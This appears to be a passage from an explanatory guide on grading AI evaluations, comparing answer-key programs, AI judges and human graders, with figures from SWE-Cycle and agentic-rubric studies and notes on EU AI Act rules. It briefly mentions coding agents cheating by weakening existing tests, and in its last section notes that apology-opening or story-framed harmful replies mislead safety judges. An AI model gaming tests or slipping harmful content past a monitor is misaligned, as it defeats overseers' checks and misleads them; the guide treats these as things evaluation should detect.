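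This problem is likely to be worst where the check covers least. Programs captured nearly 80% of the predictable preference on the bounty questions in code and maths, but 37% for story upvotes in fiction, which left more room for a hidden difference. Even a small omission can matter if what is left out varies between groups. Clear writing was among the qualities the written criteria most often missed, and an explanation that is clear to a native speaker may not be clear to someone still learning the language.

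The choice of tasks can also favour one group. LiveBench leaves out open-ended requests. Suppose group A uses a chatbot for checkable tasks, such as homework and code, 70% of the time, while group B does so 30% of the time and mostly asks for letters and advice. If a developer raises the success rate on checkable tasks by 10 points and changes nothing else, group A's overall success rate rises by 7 points and group B's by 3. The benchmark would show a 10-point improvement for both groups.

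## Choosing between a judge, a verifiable label and a human grader

The right grader depends on the claim the evaluator wants to make. "This chatbot gives dialect speakers as many right answers" and "this chatbot is as helpful to dialect speakers" need different evidence, even if both claims concern the same conversations. Once the evaluator has written the claim down, five questions usually settle the choice:

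1. Does the claim concern something with a checkable answer? If it does, start with a program. If it doesn't, the choice is between a judge and people.
2. Does the check cover most of the construct? If it doesn't, narrow the claim to what the check covers, or add a second score for the rest.
3. Could the judge's known biases produce the difference being claimed? If they could, the judge's raw scores can't support the claim.
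4. Are there trusted labels for each group? If there are, the evaluator can correct each group's average separately. If there aren't, the evaluator should collect some before using a judge to compare the groups.
5. What does a wrong grade cost, and who pays? If a student could fail or an applicant could lose a job, a person should make the decision.

To find out how much a check covers, the evaluator can take about 50 responses that passed it and have people grade them on everything the evaluation is meant to measure. METR used this approach when it asked maintainers to review patches that had passed their tests.

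An evaluator can estimate how much of a gap between groups a bias could explain by multiplying the largest plausible penalty from a matched-pair test by the difference in how often the groups use the penalized feature. If the penalty for informal language is at most 0.39 points, and 50% of one group's answers are informal compared with 10% of the other's, the bias can explain a gap of up to about 0.39 × 0.40 = 0.16 points. It could therefore account for all of a 0.15-point gap but not a 0.60-point gap, most of which must have another cause, possibly a second bias that nobody has tested for.

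### When each option wins

The best reason to use a verifiable label is that the writer's style can't change the verdict, as long as the checking program recognises the answer. This matters most when the groups being compared differ in features that sway judges, as speakers of two dialects do. It matters less when a developer compares two versions of a chatbot that write alike, because a judge's preference for long or confident answers will affect both about equally.

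A judge can assess qualities that no program can check, and can do so for every response instead of just a small sample. It's the best choice when those qualities matter, the texts are similar in style, and the evaluator has enough trusted labels to measure the judge's errors. Choosing between two drafts of a chatbot's instructions is a typical case.

Human grading is the best choice for decisions about individuals because a person can explain a grade, hear an appeal and take responsibility for the result. People are also the most direct source when the report is measuring their own reactions, such as whether students could follow an explanation. Human graders can be biased too, however, and some give lower marks for dialect.

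### Tests for correctness, a rubric for the rest

Many evaluations need more than one kind of grader. *SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 489 problems from existing benchmarks. The agents had to set up the software, fix the code and write tests, either as separate tasks or as one long job. The grader, SWE-Judge, is an AI agent built on Claude Opus 4.5. It gives one score based on reading the work and another based on running it.

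Keeping the review and execution scores separate shows changes that an average would hide. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 only had to fix the code, it scored 68% on review and 57% on execution. When it did the whole job, its fixes scored 61% on review and 90% on execution. The average rose from 63% to 76% even though the review score fell.

Guan and colleagues credit the higher execution score to agents running and repairing their own code, but better code can't explain the whole rise because the scoring rules also changed. In the separate task, failing any test for the bug meant a score of zero, while in the whole job a fix that passed some tests could get half marks. SWE-Judge also used the agent's own tests if it rated them good enough.

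When SWE-Judge could not see the official fix, code scores for the whole job rose from 64.3% to 82.7%. Almost all of the increase came from the review score, which suggests that the judge was giving credit to incomplete fixes. An evaluator who adds a rubric to a set of tests should therefore give the judge a reference solution where one exists.

### A judge for what the tests can't cover

Sometimes there are no tests, or running them costs too much. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had a model explore each software project and write a list of yes-or-no criteria for a good fix. The criteria covered where the changes belonged, what the issue asked for, how the code should behave, and whether the agent had cheated, for example by weakening existing tests. A second model then marked each patch without running it:

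score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3. If four criteria have weights of 3, 3, 2 and 1, a patch that misses only the one with a weight of 2 scores 7/9, or 0.78.

In a test of the method, two small models each wrote 16 patches for every problem in SWE-bench Verified, and several methods were used to pick the best one. The table shows how often the chosen patch passed the benchmark's own tests.

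| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by a model | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| A model's verdict on the patch alone | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric written after exploring the project | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubric did better than the model-written tests, so running code isn't always more reliable than reading it. This result doesn't count against good human-written tests, which defined success here. The rubric led the next best method by 3.5 to 4 points, but each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so that lead is less certain.

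Rubrics can also find faults that tests miss, but many of the faults they flag are not real. Raghavendra and colleagues looked at patches that passed the benchmark's tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. GPT-5, which had also graded the patches, classed 54% of the failed criteria as useful, for example because the patch had missed the root cause. It classed the other 46% as not useful, often because they demanded one particular solution. People should check these classifications before anyone relies on the exact split.

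Human-written fixes that the projects had accepted averaged only 0.82 on these rubrics, so a score of 0.82 doesn't mean that 18% of a patch is wrong. Choosing patches with both the rubric and model-written tests can give better results than using either alone, but a published comparison should still show the two scores separately.

### Human review of disagreements

When a program and a judge disagree, a person can decide which is right. Guan and colleagues had people review 371 disagreements between SWE-Judge and the usual test scripts. The reviewers sided with SWE-Judge in 366 of them and with the scripts in 2.

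Some of the scripts' mistakes were obvious. In tasks from the search software Apache Lucene, all 108 tests passed, but the script couldn't parse the results' format and gave a zero. In another case, an agent wrote a test that didn't check for the bug and failed on the faulty code only because it imported a function that didn't exist yet. The script gave it full marks.

The reviewers could see SWE-Judge's scores and reasoning, so the 98.6% agreement is probably too high. A second researcher rechecked 48 of the project's annotations blind and found one mistake, which is reassuring, but the sample is small. It would be better for reviewers to record their own verdicts before reading the judge's argument.

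Reviewing only disagreements also misses errors that both graders make. Suppose a judge and a teacher mark 5,000 essays and differ by more than one grade on 600. People review those 600 and a random 220 of the other 4,400. If 11 of the 220 (5%) have the wrong mark, then reviewing only the 600 would probably have missed about 220 wrong marks among the 4,400.

### EU law on grading people

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives software that sorts job applicants' CVs and exam scoring as examples. As of December 2026, the rules for these uses don't yet apply. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

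Unfinished technical standards were one reason for the delay. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had come out by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline. EU data protection law applies in the meantime.

Once the high-risk rules apply, companies that provide these systems will have to look for and correct biases likely to lead to discrimination. They will also need technical documentation and a quality management system.

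A grading system seems to fall under these rules even if a teacher approves its grades. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page classes software as high-risk if it proposes grades for work that counts toward a final evaluation. It exempts tools that only average existing grades or that flag unusual patterns in teachers' marking for a person to investigate. The Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems in May 2026, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that they are not binding.

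The amendment also affects how evaluators can collect trusted labels for each group. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 4a lets organisations that provide or use AI systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. They may do so only when it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, avoid passing it on, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

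An evaluator can make matched pairs from anonymous texts without collecting data on anyone's ethnic origin. An evaluator in the EU should therefore try matched pairs first, and would probably have to explain why they weren't enough before collecting sensitive data. The education and hiring rules don't cover benchmarks that only compare chatbots or coding agents, because those benchmarks don't grade people.

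### Does a chatbot serve dialect speakers equally well?

Dialect can sway a judge, so the main label should come from an answer key. Each question should be paired with a version written by speakers of the dialect, as in ReDial. The key doesn't measure whether users understand the replies, but the evaluator can test this by having speakers of each dialect read a reply and then solve a similar problem that also has an answer key. The two groups should be equally good at such problems before reading the replies. The evaluator can also ask the same people about the reply's tone and whether it was respectful.

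If a judge has to grade the explanations, it should see the same Standard English version of the question with both replies. This keeps the question's dialect from affecting the score, but the reply's wording can still affect it, especially if the chatbot imitates the user's dialect.

The questions may still be unnatural, and the program may still fail to extract some answers. The report should give the accuracy gap for each type of task with its uncertainty, the extraction failures for each group, and separate scores for understanding and tone. If the evaluator has only the answer key, the report should make claims only about right answers on checkable questions.

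### Marking exam essays

Essays have no answer key, and a student can lose a place at university because of a wrong grade. Trained human markers should therefore set the grades, with two independent markers for essays near a grade boundary. An AI judge can help by identifying marks that should be checked again.

Even in that limited role, a judge can introduce bias. One that marks down informal language, as Llama 3.3 70B did, would often flag informal essays that had been marked fairly, and reviewers might then lower the marks. Reviewers shouldn't see the judge's grade or know whether it was higher or lower than the original. People should also re-mark a random sample of unflagged essays, because the judge won't flag an unfair mark if it has the same bias as the marker.

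The exam board should test the markers and the judge with matched pairs. For each group of students, it should report how often two markers agreed and how often a review raised or lowered a mark. It should also get legal advice before using the judge in the EU, because a judge that grades every essay seems closer to software that proposes grades than to the exempt tool that looks for unusual marking patterns.

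For practice essays that don't affect a grade, a judge that has passed a matched-pair test is a reasonable choice, provided students can ask a teacher about its comments.

### Comparing coding agents

Audited tests should determine whether each patch works, and an AI judge with a rubric should assess the quality of the patches that pass. Maintainers should also review a random sample of each agent's patches without knowing which agent wrote them. Their decisions serve as trusted labels for checking the rubric separately for each agent.

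A judge may favour agents built on its own model family. Guan and colleagues tested for this by having both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 grade the same work. Opus was slightly more generous overall, but it gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 no meaningful advantage over the other agents, and the agents ranked the same under both judges. However, the average share of whole jobs with a perfect score was 6.3% under Opus and 4.2% under GPT-5.4, so these percentages are hard to interpret without knowing which judge was used.

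The evaluator should report test results, rubric scores and maintainers' decisions in separate columns, because the best agent may differ between them. In SWE-Cycle, when agents only had to fix the code, GPT-5.4 had the highest review score, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest execution score. A team that will rewrite the code may care most about execution, while one that has to maintain it for years should give more weight to review.

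### Scoring whether a reply is harmful

A program can check for some kinds of harm. For example, if an AI agent was supposed to keep a password secret, the program can search its messages for the password. Deciding whether a written reply gives dangerous help usually takes judgment, so the trusted label should come from trained human graders who use a written definition of harm. An AI judge can screen all the replies and send the suspicious ones to those graders.

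Missing a harmful reply usually does more harm than a false alarm, which takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, so the judge should flag doubtful cases. Suppose 100 of 10,000 replies are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of those but also flags 3% of the safe ones. It will flag 90 + 297 = 387 replies. Fewer than a quarter of them are harmful, but reviewers only have to read 387 replies instead of 10,000.

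The other 10 harmful replies are among the 9,613 that the judge passed, and a random sample of 500 from that group would probably include none of them. To measure how many harmful replies the judge misses, the evaluator should also test it on replies that people have already labelled as harmful. Some of these should open with an apology or take the form of a story, since both have misled safety judges.

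The evaluator should report the share of harmful replies the judge missed and the share of safe ones it flagged, separately for each style, language and dialect. If the judge often misses harmful content in stories, an attack that asks for a story will seem to fail when it has worked.
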